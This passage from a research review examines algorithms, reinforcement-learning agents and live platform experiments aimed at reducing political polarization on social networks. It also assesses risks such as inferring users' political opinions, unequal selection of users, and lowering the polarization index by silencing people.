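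The objective used by Cinus and colleagues assumes that expressed opinions average zero whenever internal opinions do. This is guaranteed only when influence is balanced in both directions, so it can fail when links are one-way. Suppose A, B and C have internal opinions of +1, 0 and −1. B and C follow only A, A follows only B, and each gives equal weight to their feed and their internal opinion. They express 2/3, 1/3 and −1/6, which average +0.28. A platform that reweights feeds can therefore shift the average opinion as well as narrow the spread, and it should monitor both.

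### Recommenders that avoid disagreement

Ordinary recommenders may increase polarization. People tend to dislike disagreement, so a platform that wants to keep its users happy has a reason to show them less of it. Chitra and Musco (2020) modelled a network administrator who repeatedly adjusts links to minimize disagreement. According to Rácz and Rigobon, the administrator greatly increased polarization unless the objective included an extra restraining term, known as regularization.

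This can happen in the line of four users with internal opinions +1, +1, −1 and −1. At first, the polarization index is 0.35 and total disagreement is 0.90. If the recommender moves half the weight of the middle link to the two outer links, disagreement falls to 0.82, but the index rises to 0.49. If it moves all the weight, disagreement falls to zero and the index reaches 1, because each user is then linked only to someone with the same opinion.

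The recommender in this example has no political objective and works without information about the subject of the dispute. Its designers could avoid the result by penalizing polarization in the objective or by limiting how far the feed may drift from the links users chose.

### When internal opinions are unknown

All these methods except the simple rule for popular accounts need estimates of people's opinions. Rácz and Rigobon also consider a planner who has no such estimates and prepares for the worst case. They prove that minimizing the worst possible polarization is equivalent to maximizing the network's spectral gap, a number that is small when few links connect two large parts of the network. The planner therefore adds links between those parts. This never makes the worst case worse, but it can increase polarization for the opinions people actually hold.

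Another approach is to learn from the results of earlier interventions. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, balancing those that have done well against those it has hardly tried. In a paper for ICLR 2026, Cinus and co-authors use a low-rank bandit method to reduce polarization and disagreement when internal opinions are unknown.

The formula for $P + D$ explains why this is feasible. Written out, it is

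$$P + D = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,\bar{s}_i \bar{s}_j$$

The platform can calculate every $Q_{ij}$ from the links, but it doesn't know the products $\bar{s}_i\bar{s}_j$. A network of 1,000 users has about half a million different products, all determined by 1,000 opinions. This structure is called "low-rank", and it greatly reduces what the algorithm has to learn.

Time could still be a serious obstacle. If each trial yields only one overall reading, estimating 1,000 opinions could take roughly 1,000 trials, or about 19 years at one a week. The algorithm may find a good intervention long before it has estimated every opinion, but people's opinions would have to stay fixed throughout the trials.

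### A recommender trained to reduce polarization

Chochlakis (2025) trained a deep Q-network in *Using Recommendations to Reduce Opinion Polarization in Social Networks*, a thesis supervised by Spyropoulos at the Technical University of Crete. Like the reinforcement-learning version of PACIFIER, the network scores actions by their long-term reward. The simulation has 50 users in two camps centred on +0.5 and −0.5. In each round, it picks a user at random, and the network chooses whose post to show that user.

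The state contains everyone's current opinion and a marker for the user who will see the post. It contains no links, so the agent has to learn who follows whom by trial and error, and each trained agent is specific to one network. A post changes the reader's opinion only if the reader follows the author and their opinions are at most 0.5 apart. The reward is the distance the reader moves towards zero, or −0.05 if the post has no effect.

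An episode counts as a win when the average distance from zero falls to 0.25. It counts as a loss if a gap wider than 0.5 opens between two groups, because neither can then influence the other. Chochlakis trained agents on ten networks and tested each for 1,000 episodes. Agents that looked ahead won about 97% of episodes, compared with 80% for a greedy agent, whose results ranged from 55% on one network to 100% on another. Results were similar on networks of 100 users.

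Looking ahead matters when, for example, three users at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 follow one another. If the user at 0.5 sees the post from 0.1, the simulation moves them to 0.18 and the agent receives a reward of 0.32. A greedy agent would take the reward, but the user at 0.9 would then be too far from the other two to be influenced. A more patient agent would accept the small penalty for showing a post that changes nothing, keeping the middle user in place until the user at 0.9 had moved inwards.

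The simulated users are much easier to influence than real ones. One post from someone whose opinion is 0.4 away moves a simulated user 80% of the way to that opinion, whereas most participants in the online estimation experiment gave the whole group less than half the weight. Simulated users also have no internal opinion to draw them back. Chochlakis compared the agent only with differently trained versions of itself, so the results show the value of planning in this simulation but not whether a simple hand-written rule would do as well.

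### Agents with related goals

In *Opinion shaping in social networks using reinforcement learning*, Borkar and Reiffers-Masson use similar techniques to maximize average influence over the long run rather than to reduce polarization. Their model is a variant of the DeGroot model, in which people average one another's opinions and have no fixed internal opinion to return to. Some users are stubborn, some respond to the campaign and the rest do neither. The effort spent on responsive users comes from a shared budget, which rules out standard reinforcement-learning methods. The researchers instead use a form of policy gradient, which gradually adjusts the policy's settings in the direction that improves the result. They also cover the case where the campaigner observes only some interactions. They tested the method with mathematical analysis and numerical experiments, not data from a platform.

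*Mitigating radicalization in recommender systems by rewiring graph with deep reinforcement learning* (Berjawi, Fenza and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, DRLGR, that learns to rewire links in a recommendation graph, one at a time, to lower a score for how much radical content users encounter. On video and news datasets, the agent kept lowering the score for longer than a hand-designed rule, which sometimes worked faster at first but then levelled off. A platform that can make only a few changes might therefore do better with the simpler rule. A lower score wouldn't show that opposing camps had moved closer, since people can stop seeing radical content and still see only moderate content from their own side.

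In *Risk-aware Flow Tuning for Collective Emotion in Social Media*, Wang, Hill and Herrmann (2026) mainly target harmful exposure. They divide users into groups and train one agent per group, with a shared evaluator during training. Each agent observes a summary of its group, including engagement, the share of negative posts, the mix of topics and the agent's own recent actions. It then sets two controls between 0 and 1. "Friction" slows the spread of posts and spaces out repeated exposure to a topic. "Balance" gives more room to existing posts that are corrective, positive or varied.

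The reward penalizes a high peak in negative exposure, time spent above a risk threshold, and what the researchers call polarization. This last term is how far users' emotions differ from a neutral baseline, not how far apart their opinions are. The agents must also keep engagement above a minimum. Wang, Hill and Herrmann fitted a simulator to Twitter data on COVID-19 and mpox and compared the controller with two blunter interventions.

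| Method | Peak negative exposure | Exposure above threshold | Emotional divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 0.237 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| Removing top users | 0.283 | 1.84 | 0.78 |
| Down-ranking negative topics | 0.418 | 3.67 | 0.81 |

In the last column, balance alone reduced emotional divergence to 0.30, while friction alone left it at 0.75, so balance was responsible for most of the improvement. These results are the most impressive in the table but also the least informative, because the simulator raises a user's mood by a set amount for every corrective post shown. Real users might ignore such posts or find them irritating, and no test inside this simulator could detect that.

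The researchers also say the controls act without inspecting content. This is hard to reconcile with balance, since somebody has to decide which posts are corrective. People could dispute that decision, particularly early in an epidemic, when the evidence is still changing.

*Integration of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Agent-based Simulation* (Lomasto, Camoia and colleagues, 2026) describes a "super-agent" designed to counter false news. It oversees 100 simulated users, who each support a false story, support the true one or have no opinion. Users change sides when a large enough share of their neighbours supports the other story. The agent observes the share of users spreading the false story, the average opinion and the position of the most influential spreaders. It can issue a warning, repeat the true story to chosen users, lock some users into supporting the true story, or do nothing.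 Its reward is higher when the false story stops spreading and when opinion favours the true one.

Lomasto and colleagues ran each setting 300 times and counted the runs in which the false story reached more than half the users. When users were highly credulous, the agent had to act every two time steps to bring that count below half the runs on average. When users were moderately credulous, acting every five steps was enough to help. When they were sceptical, the story rarely spread even without intervention.

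The experiment compared the learned agent only with no intervention, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning and how much from the actions themselves. One action makes the five best-connected users support the true story permanently, which might achieve much of the benefit without any learning. The agent also aims to get everyone onto one side, which suits a factual question with a known answer but would be alarming in an ordinary political dispute.

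### When more contact doesn't bring people together

The link and feed methods based on the Friedkin-Johnsen model assume that people move towards the opinions they see. Rácz and Rigobon acknowledge that their strategy of linking people who disagree depends on this assumption, and that in reality exposure to very different opinions may have no effect or even strengthen the original view. The laboratory studies described earlier found no sign of people moving apart, but the best strategy in a model changes even if very different opinions simply have no effect.

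Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 users who each began by following about 15 others. Opinions range from −1 to +1, and only posts within 0.45 of a user's opinion can change it. Users sometimes unfollow an account whose post falls outside that range and instead follow someone whose recommended post they agree with. Linking two committed opponents would therefore change neither person's opinion, and the link might soon disappear.

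Reposting made this problem worse. When users adapted slowly enough for the network to separate into like-minded groups before opinions diverged, they almost always reached consensus if nobody could repost. With reposting, many of these networks ended up polarized, and users changed whom they followed 34% more often. A like-minded account can repost a distant opinion into a user's feed, and the user may respond by unfollowing that account. More varied exposure can thus lead people to drop a contact who would have influenced them.

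Recommending posts close to users' existing opinions tended to make networks separate earlier when social influence and unfollowing were about equally strong. In networks that eventually reached consensus, it often helped avoid a period of high polarization on the way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a platform should begin with varied posts that are still within the range of opinions users will consider, and give reposts less prominence. Once groups have hardened, the researchers recommend suggesting new contacts based on shared connections instead. These proposals come from a simulation and depend on the range of opinions users will consider, which a platform would have to estimate.

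Biased assimilation leads to different advice. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, two linked users at 0.8 and 0.2 move closer together if the bias strength is 1, stay where they are if it is 2, and move apart if it is 3. At a strength of 1, a clear opponent therefore moderates people, while a neutral contact, as shown earlier, does not. Under bounded confidence, people ignore such an opponent. A recommender trained on one of these models could learn to show the very posts that fail under the other, and its training score would not reflect the problem.

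## Evidence from simulated users and live platforms

No research group or platform appears to have published a live test of a learned policy that chooses users, links or feeds to reduce polarization. As of early December 2026, GNN-GreedyExt, PACIFIER and the agents that rewire links have acted only on stored graphs and simulated users. A platform could have run a live test without publishing it.

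Two live experiments come fairly close to testing a learned agent. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge invited researchers to submit new feed algorithms and tested five on thousands of Americans for six months. Language models scored the posts, but people wrote the ranking rules, and the system did not learn from whether polarization fell. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky that randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds. One feed gives less weight to politically extreme users, so it acts on selected people, as PACIFIER does. But it selects them by a fixed rule, and it is meant to correct users' beliefs about other people's hostility rather than to bring opinions together.

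The remaining evidence covers individual actions an agent would take, such as changing a user's feed, exposing them to opponents, persuading them or banning them. Most of the feed experiments measure affective polarization, whereas the agents are designed to lower an index calculated from users' opinions.

### Platforms populated by language models

More detailed simulations replace the averaging rule with a language model. Researchers give the model a description of a person, show it some posts and ask what that person would do next. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 of these users, whose ages, party loyalties and interests came from a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Each timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the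 user followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

Even this simple platform split along party lines. Its average score on a standard measure of separation was −0.84, meaning only about 8% of follower links joined people from different political groups. About a tenth of the users had more than three quarters of all followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes that other researchers had proposed.

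| Change to the platform | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts in order of time | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, but extreme users gained relative influence |
| Show fewer heavily reposted posts | The most-followed user had 132 followers, with no effect on party separation |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little change on any measure |
| Show more posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | Links between political groups rose from about 8% to 13%, but attention became more concentrated |
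| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more, with little effect on separation |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

The third change most resembles what a link-recommending agent does, and it failed because users kept engaging with posts from their own side. Larooij and Törnberg treat all their results as upper limits because the changes were more drastic than a commercial platform would accept. Those limits are doubtful for the first four changes, which altered only the five posts from unfollowed accounts and left the other half of the timeline alone. Larooij and Törnberg also measured only who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone changed their mind.

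In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 agents tried to persuade one another about American party politics and then reported their own positions on a five-point scale from left to right. Most began near the middle and moved into two camps. Once the camps had settled, the researchers introduced one of five interventions and followed the agents for five more steps. The table shows how much the agents' average distance from neutral, which can range from 0 to 2, fell after each intervention.

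| Intervention | Fall in average distance from neutral (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Tell agents to be open to persuasion | 0.120 to 0.184 |
| Add influencers who send everyone neutral messages | 0.051 to 0.177 |
| Make agents interact at random | 0.013 to 0.061 |
| Let agents hear only from moderate opponents | 0.011 to 0.027 |
| Tell agents to seek out people with different views | 0.001 to 0.011 |

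The first two interventions reduced polarization by 11.8% and 8.8%, while hearing from moderate opponents reduced it by about 2%. Changing whom the agents heard from therefore did much less than changing how they listened. But the most successful intervention was to instruct the agents to be persuadable, which no platform can do with its users.

Adding neutral influencers is more realistic and resembles ModerateExpressed, but Piao and colleagues added new accounts that reached everybody, whereas a moderation agent has to neutralize existing accounts whose followers chose them for their views. The size of the effect also varied with the set-up. In a separate experiment, neutral influencers lowered polarization by 28.5%. The intervals in the table probably understate the uncertainty, because each is based on six consecutive steps of a simulation rather than six independent runs.

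Piao and colleagues also found that when their agents had a static or random network instead of forming their own links, the two camps did not form, and one side's opinions dominated. If real polarization similarly depends on people choosing new contacts, moderation agents, which plan on fixed graphs, do not account for part of what they are meant to counteract.

### Whether the simulated results hold up

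Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt an earlier echo-chamber simulation by Chenxi Wang and colleagues to see which parts produced its result. On networks with a few highly connected users, the copy behaved much like the original. Polarization rose by 0.590, compared with 0.584, and neighbours' opinions became more alike. On two other kinds of network, the changes were similar in direction to the original's, but some differed in size.

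Sarangi and colleagues then moved the agents to a platform like Twitter and changed one component at a time. In the table, neighbour correlation is positive when linked agents hold similar opinions, as in an echo chamber.

| Version of the agents | Final polarization | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original memory design, GPT-4o-mini | 2.990 | 0.411 |
| Simpler memory | 2.641 | 0.193 |
| Simpler memory, no reminder of the agent's own past decisions | 2.391 | 0.120 |
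| Original memory design, Qwen3.5-4B | 2.605 | −0.110 |

The echo chamber disappeared when the simulation used a different language model, even though the simulated users and their network stayed the same. An intervention that worked well with the first model might therefore have had no echo chamber to reduce with the other.

The same team found that a technical limit can hide the effect of an intervention. In a second simulation, they compared a recommendation algorithm with a chronological feed. When agents could take at most 12 actions per turn, the two feeds seemed equally engaging because agents nearly always reached the limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, agents took 16.9 actions with the recommender and 15.6 without it. Both figures are unrealistically high for people who have just seen ten posts. Prompts that made the agents behave more realistically shrank or removed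 the difference.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that the layout of an instruction can change how agents behave. They had agents play ten rounds of a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Describing the same self-interested character in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have missed the large effect of layout on GPT-5.2.

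In Ye and colleagues' simulation of an online debate about regulating AI, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%. Changing how much agents remembered made no significant difference, although memory considerably affected Sarangi and colleagues' results. It is therefore hard to predict which details of a simulation are safe to ignore. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about platform policy need the most extensive checks of how results vary with such details, because someone may act on those claims.

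### How far simulated users stand in for people

A stable simulation could still misrepresent people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this person by person in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic and asked again. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and initial opinion.

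Five of the six models showed no overall bias, but they were often wrong about individuals, with average errors of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Real participants usually kept their opinion, and when they changed it, they tended to move further than the models predicted. The models predicted small changes too often and in most cases put too many people at neutral. They also failed to predict which comments participants would find convincing.

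Those errors would make almost any attempt at moderation look more effective than it is, because simulated users would change their opinions too readily and be too likely to end up in the middle. The models performed much worse when they had to infer participants' initial opinions, and demographic and personality details didn't make up for the missing information. A simulation that runs for many rounds could have this problem even if it starts from real survey answers, because every round after the first begins with opinions that the model produced.

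The most favourable comparison between simulated users and people comes from an experiment on news. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed real tweets to 13,835 simulated users over 20 steps. Adding two news posts to a feed of 40 raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Moving those two posts to the top raised it to 40.8%. The simulated effect was in the same direction as in an earlier experiment that added news to people's feeds, and it was similar in size after Li and colleagues adjusted for the amount of news added.

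That comparison covers only adding news. There is no human result to compare with the much larger effect of moving news to the top, and paying attention to news isn't the same as becoming less polarized. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which interventions to try on people. They could help a platform rule out some bad ideas this way, but their effect sizes should not be used in forecasts.

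### Changing what people see in their feeds

Live experiments with feeds avoid these problems because real people read the posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) reordered posts in participants' X feeds as they loaded, without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers showed participants either more or fewer of them. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. Changing exposure to those posts shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point feeling thermometer.

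Earlier experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had by contrast detected no effect on affective polarization. During the 2020 election, academics and the company changed the feeds of consenting users for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in their sample. Other teams removed reshared posts or political advertisements.

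The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues raises particular doubts about moderation agents because it tested an approach many of them use. It reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources, but their opinions did not become measurably less extreme. One explanation is that a post's tone matters more than its source. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, while the Meta experiments changed the order or source of posts regardless of content.

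The largest and longest of the independent tests is the one that grew out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each of them either the platform's usual feeds or one of five alternatives:

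- One moved compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts up.
- Another did the same and moved insults and outrage down.
- A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties.
- The last added news from credible outlets of varied political leanings.

Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of widening. Part of the narrowing came from participants feeling cooler towards their own party, which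 not everyone would count as an improvement.

Two of the five feeds had statistically significant effects of their own. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones lowered the index by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news lowered it by 0.044. The news feed didn't make people measurably better informed. Across all five feeds, trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but empathy between the parties and support for political violence didn't change significantly. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, mostly because of the news feed and the one that challenged stereotypes. They spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X.

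An effect this small should be interpreted with some caution. The study had ten main outcomes, and with that many independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. But the effects of all five feeds were in the same direction, and the overall shift is close to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Even the Meta experiments could have missed a shift this small, so the two sets of results may disagree less than they seem to.

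Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everybody's feed, for two reasons. Their extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing, and politicians and journalists might post differently if constructive posts reached more people. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test them because it treated scattered individuals.

X's algorithm seems to influence opinions without changing how people feel about the other party. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned American users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching the algorithm on moved people towards more conservative positions on several current issues, while switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected affective polarization.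 The asymmetry is probably because people who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. Links that people form under a ranking change are therefore harder for a platform to reverse than the change itself.

### Hearing from the other side

Many link-based agents depend on contact between opponents bringing their opinions closer. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of this on a live platform. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, they paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that retweeted politicians, commentators and organizations from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

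Later work gives little reason to expect such a backlash in general. Levy (2021), in *Social media, news consumption, and polarization*, offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. People who received news from the other side became slightly less hostile to the opposing party, but their political opinions didn't change. Stray and colleagues put the drop in hostility at just under one point on the thermometer. The laboratory studies described earlier also count against a general backlash.

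The kind of message may explain some of the difference. Bail and colleagues' participants received posts from the other side's political leaders and advocates, while Levy's received news from outlets they had agreed to follow. A link-recommending agent that connects users to the most extreme opponents, as some greedy rules do, would show them messages more like those from Bail's bot.

Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from an outlet on the opposing political side, even after they subscribed to it. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a new link of weight 1 immediately has as much influence as any other, but on a real platform the ranking algorithm might show the new contact's posts so rarely that the link has almost no weight.

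Levy's results are a particular problem for the polarization index because hostility fell while opinions did not change. An agent that judged the intervention by the index would have recorded no progress. An operator relying on that agent, but concerned mainly with hostility, would therefore have rejected an intervention that helped a little.

### Conversations that aim to persuade

ModerateInternal assumes that somebody can change the chosen users' private opinions. The strongest evidence that this is possible at scale now comes from studies of conversations with AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

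How an AI tries to persuade people greatly affects how much their opinions change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For some, a chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. An agent that tried to moderate people's views in passing, without their noticing, would apparently achieve very little.

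The effect of an open conversation can last, though not always in full. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that answered their specific reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. Political opinions seem to revert more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up with some participants after a month and found that around 40% of the initial shift remained. A false belief about an event may be easier to change permanently than a political preference, which friends and news sources keep reinforcing.

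Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and to talk, whereas the users an agent selects have not, and a committed activist might well end the conversation. The AI systems also argued for one side of an issue or against a particular belief. Persuading someone that the midpoint is right is a different task, because a user who finds the other side's argument convincing has no reason to stop exactly at zero.

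There is less evidence about ModerateExpressed. No published trial seems to have paid popular partisan accounts to present both sides and then measured their followers' opinions. The closest live result comes from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where one feed challenged stereotypes by including posts in which liberal figures supported conservative positions or conservative figures supported liberal ones. The feed's effect on affective polarization wasn't statistically significant by itself, and users liked the feed less than their usual one.

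### Suspending accounts

Platforms have removed influential users many times, so the evidence on node removal comes from real events. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, studied the bans of three well-known figures, including the broadcaster Alex Jones. Using more than 49 million tweets, they found that people talked about all three much less after the bans. The banned users' supporters also posted less, and their posts became less toxic.

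In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, researchers at Meta, examined six operations in which Facebook removed groups of leaders from hate organizations by banning known members. Afterward, people on the edge of each organization's audience saw and produced less hateful content. Those closest to the banned members reacted against the ban at first, but over time they too engaged less with the network and with hateful content.

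Removing some users can lead others to leave. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, found that the banned users' followers shared less misinformation afterwards. Many other people who had spread misinformation left Twitter voluntarily. A model that deletes one node and keeps all the others would not predict these departures, which also make it harder to tell how far the remaining users changed their behaviour.

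Users banned from one platform may also stay active on another. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) tracked people who moved to Gab, a platform with looser rules, after Twitter or Reddit banned them. They became more active and more toxic there, although their potential audience was smaller. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* found that banned users on Gettr were about five times as active as similar people who still had Twitter accounts, but greater use of Gettr wasn't associated with a substantial rise in toxicity. People with accounts on both platforms were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with opponents.

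These studies did not survey followers' opinions, so their findings do not necessarily contradict the twelve-user example, in which removing a hub raised the polarization index to its maximum. After a leader is banned, followers may post less and use milder language while their opinions stay the same or become more extreme. The platforms also banned people for breaking rules. Users could react quite differently if an agent removed a courteous person because of their position in the graph.

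### Real effects beside the model's assumptions

None of the live results come close to the complete and permanent neutrality that the model assumes.

| Intervention | Assumption in the model | Nearest real result |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade a user | The private opinion becomes zero permanently | One open conversation moved opinion by 21 points; in another experiment, about 40% of the shift remained after a month |
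| Have a user voice a neutral opinion | Followers keep listening as before | No direct test |
| Change feeds | People move towards what they see | Feelings about the parties shifted by up to about two points in 100, or not detectably |
| Add a link to an opponent | Both people move closer together | Some people moved further away in one experiment; in another, hostility fell slightly and opinions stayed the same |
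| Remove a user | The user disappears and everyone else stays | Remaining followers posted less toxic material, some users left, and some banned users moved elsewhere |

The persuasion results give a rough estimate for the twelve-user network with two hubs. If the 21 points are on a scale from 0 to 100, they equal 0.42 on the model's scale from −1 to +1, so a follower at +1 would move to +0.58 instead of 0. If 40% of that shift remained a month later, the follower would be back at about +0.83.

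| What happens to one follower's private opinion | Polarization index |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.625 |
| Complete conversion, as the model assumes | 0.545 |
| Immediately after one open conversation | 0.585 |
| One month later | 0.608 |
| After eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.623 |

One open conversation initially has half the effect that the model predicts, and a little over a fifth after a month. To match one complete conversion at that point, an operator would have to persuade all five of the hub's followers, which would leave the index at 0.542. A budget of ten conversions therefore becomes about fifty conversations, or a smaller number repeated regularly. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it combines the best average results from different experiments and assumes that a person at the extreme is as easy to move as anyone else.

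Partial effects could also change which users an agent should choose. If conversion is complete and permanent, the best target depends only on opinions and links. If users differ in how far their opinions move and how quickly they revert, a persuadable user in an ordinary position may be a better target than a stubborn one in an ideal position. The version of PACIFIER that assigns each user a cost could represent some of these differences, but an operator would first need to measure how persuadable users are.

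These calculations still rely on the Friedkin-Johnsen model's prediction of how one follower's change spreads to everyone else. The feed and persuasion experiments measured the people they treated, not their friends. The suspension studies did find changes among users who hadn't been banned, but in their behaviour, not their opinions. To test the prediction directly, a platform would have to try to persuade consenting users in some communities and none in others, then survey the contacts whom nobody had tried to persuade.

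## Risks and the safeguards to require

The first risk arises before an agent has changed anything, because the agent needs an estimate of each user's political opinion.

### Inferring political opinions

Any method that infers opinions from follows or retweets will misclassify some people. A journalist may follow only the candidate they cover, and a critic may retweet a post to mock it.

Even a fairly accurate classifier wrongly flags many people when the group it is meant to find is small. Suppose 5% of a platform's million users are committed partisans, and the classifier correctly classifies 90% of partisans and 90% of everyone else. It will flag 45,000 partisans and 95,000 other people, so about two thirds of the people it flags are not committed partisans.

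Some of these errors can make an intervention appear to work when it hasn't. Suppose the data wrongly list one neutral follower's opinion as +1 in the earlier twelve-user network, where two linked hubs from opposite camps have five followers each. The operator talks to that follower and changes the entry to zero. The recalculated polarization index falls from 0.625 to 0.545, although nobody has changed their mind. The operator could discover this only by asking users what they think before and after the conversation.

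Estimates of people's political opinions are also dangerous in themselves, because a hostile employer or a government looking for opponents could use a list of names and political scores long after the campaign ends. Some interventions don't need such a list. The worst-case method of Rácz and Rigobon adds links using only the structure of the network, so an operator who wants to score individuals should have to explain why a method of that kind would be inadequate.

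### Who gets selected

An agent can burden one group more than another. The simplest check is to divide the number of people it selects from each group by the size of the group. The table shows this share for the first ten users the greedy method chose in the 2016 election network of Matakos and colleagues.

| Group | Users | Among the first ten picks | Selected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump followers | 8,336 | 5 | 6.0 |
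| Clinton followers | 7,715 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Followers of both | 2,216 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Top 5% by number of links | 913 | 9 | 98.6 |
| Everyone else | 17,354 | 1 | 0.6 |

The two camps come out nearly even, but ten picks are too few to show that the method treats them equally. Nine partisans chosen at random would split seven to two or worse about 18% of the time, so an assessor should check the whole planned list. Selection differs much more by number of links. The best-connected users are about 170 times as likely to be on the list as everyone else. That may be reasonable, since prominent people influence more of the network, but a small community with only a few prominent members could lose most of its public voices.

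The near-even result is also partly due to the camps' similar size. The index measures each opinion's distance from the average, so a smaller camp counts as more extreme, as in the hashtag network. If 90% of users hold +1 and 10% hold −1, the minority accounts for 90% of the index before users influence one another, so an agent could score well by moderating almost only the minority.

Equal selection rates alone would not show that an intervention is fair. An operator might select users from both camps at the same rate but pay those in one to post balanced material and suspend those in the other, or misclassify one group far more often. An assessor also needs each group's error rate and the types of action its users received.

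### Lowering the index by silencing people

An agent rewarded for lowering the index can earn that reward by silencing users as well as by persuading them. If it may remove users, it can delete all ten followers in the twelve-user network and keep only the two hubs, who moderate each other. The index then falls from 0.625 to 0.111 because the calculation includes only the remaining users. Counting the ten banned users at their private opinions gives an index of 0.85, higher than at the start. Using the variance of opinions instead would create a different loophole, since banning one entire camp would reduce the variance to zero.

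Intimidation can have a similar effect without a ban. If one follower stops posting about politics and the software records the silence as a neutral opinion, the index drops to 0.570 even if nobody else changes. This drop is about 70% of the gain from converting that follower. To prevent this, an operator should fix the population at the start and keep surveying people who leave or fall silent.

### Reversing the objective

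The same technique can increase polarization. PACIFIER's reward is the negative of the polarization remaining after each pick, and training would work just as well with the sign reversed. Several researchers have studied how much damage an attacker could do in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

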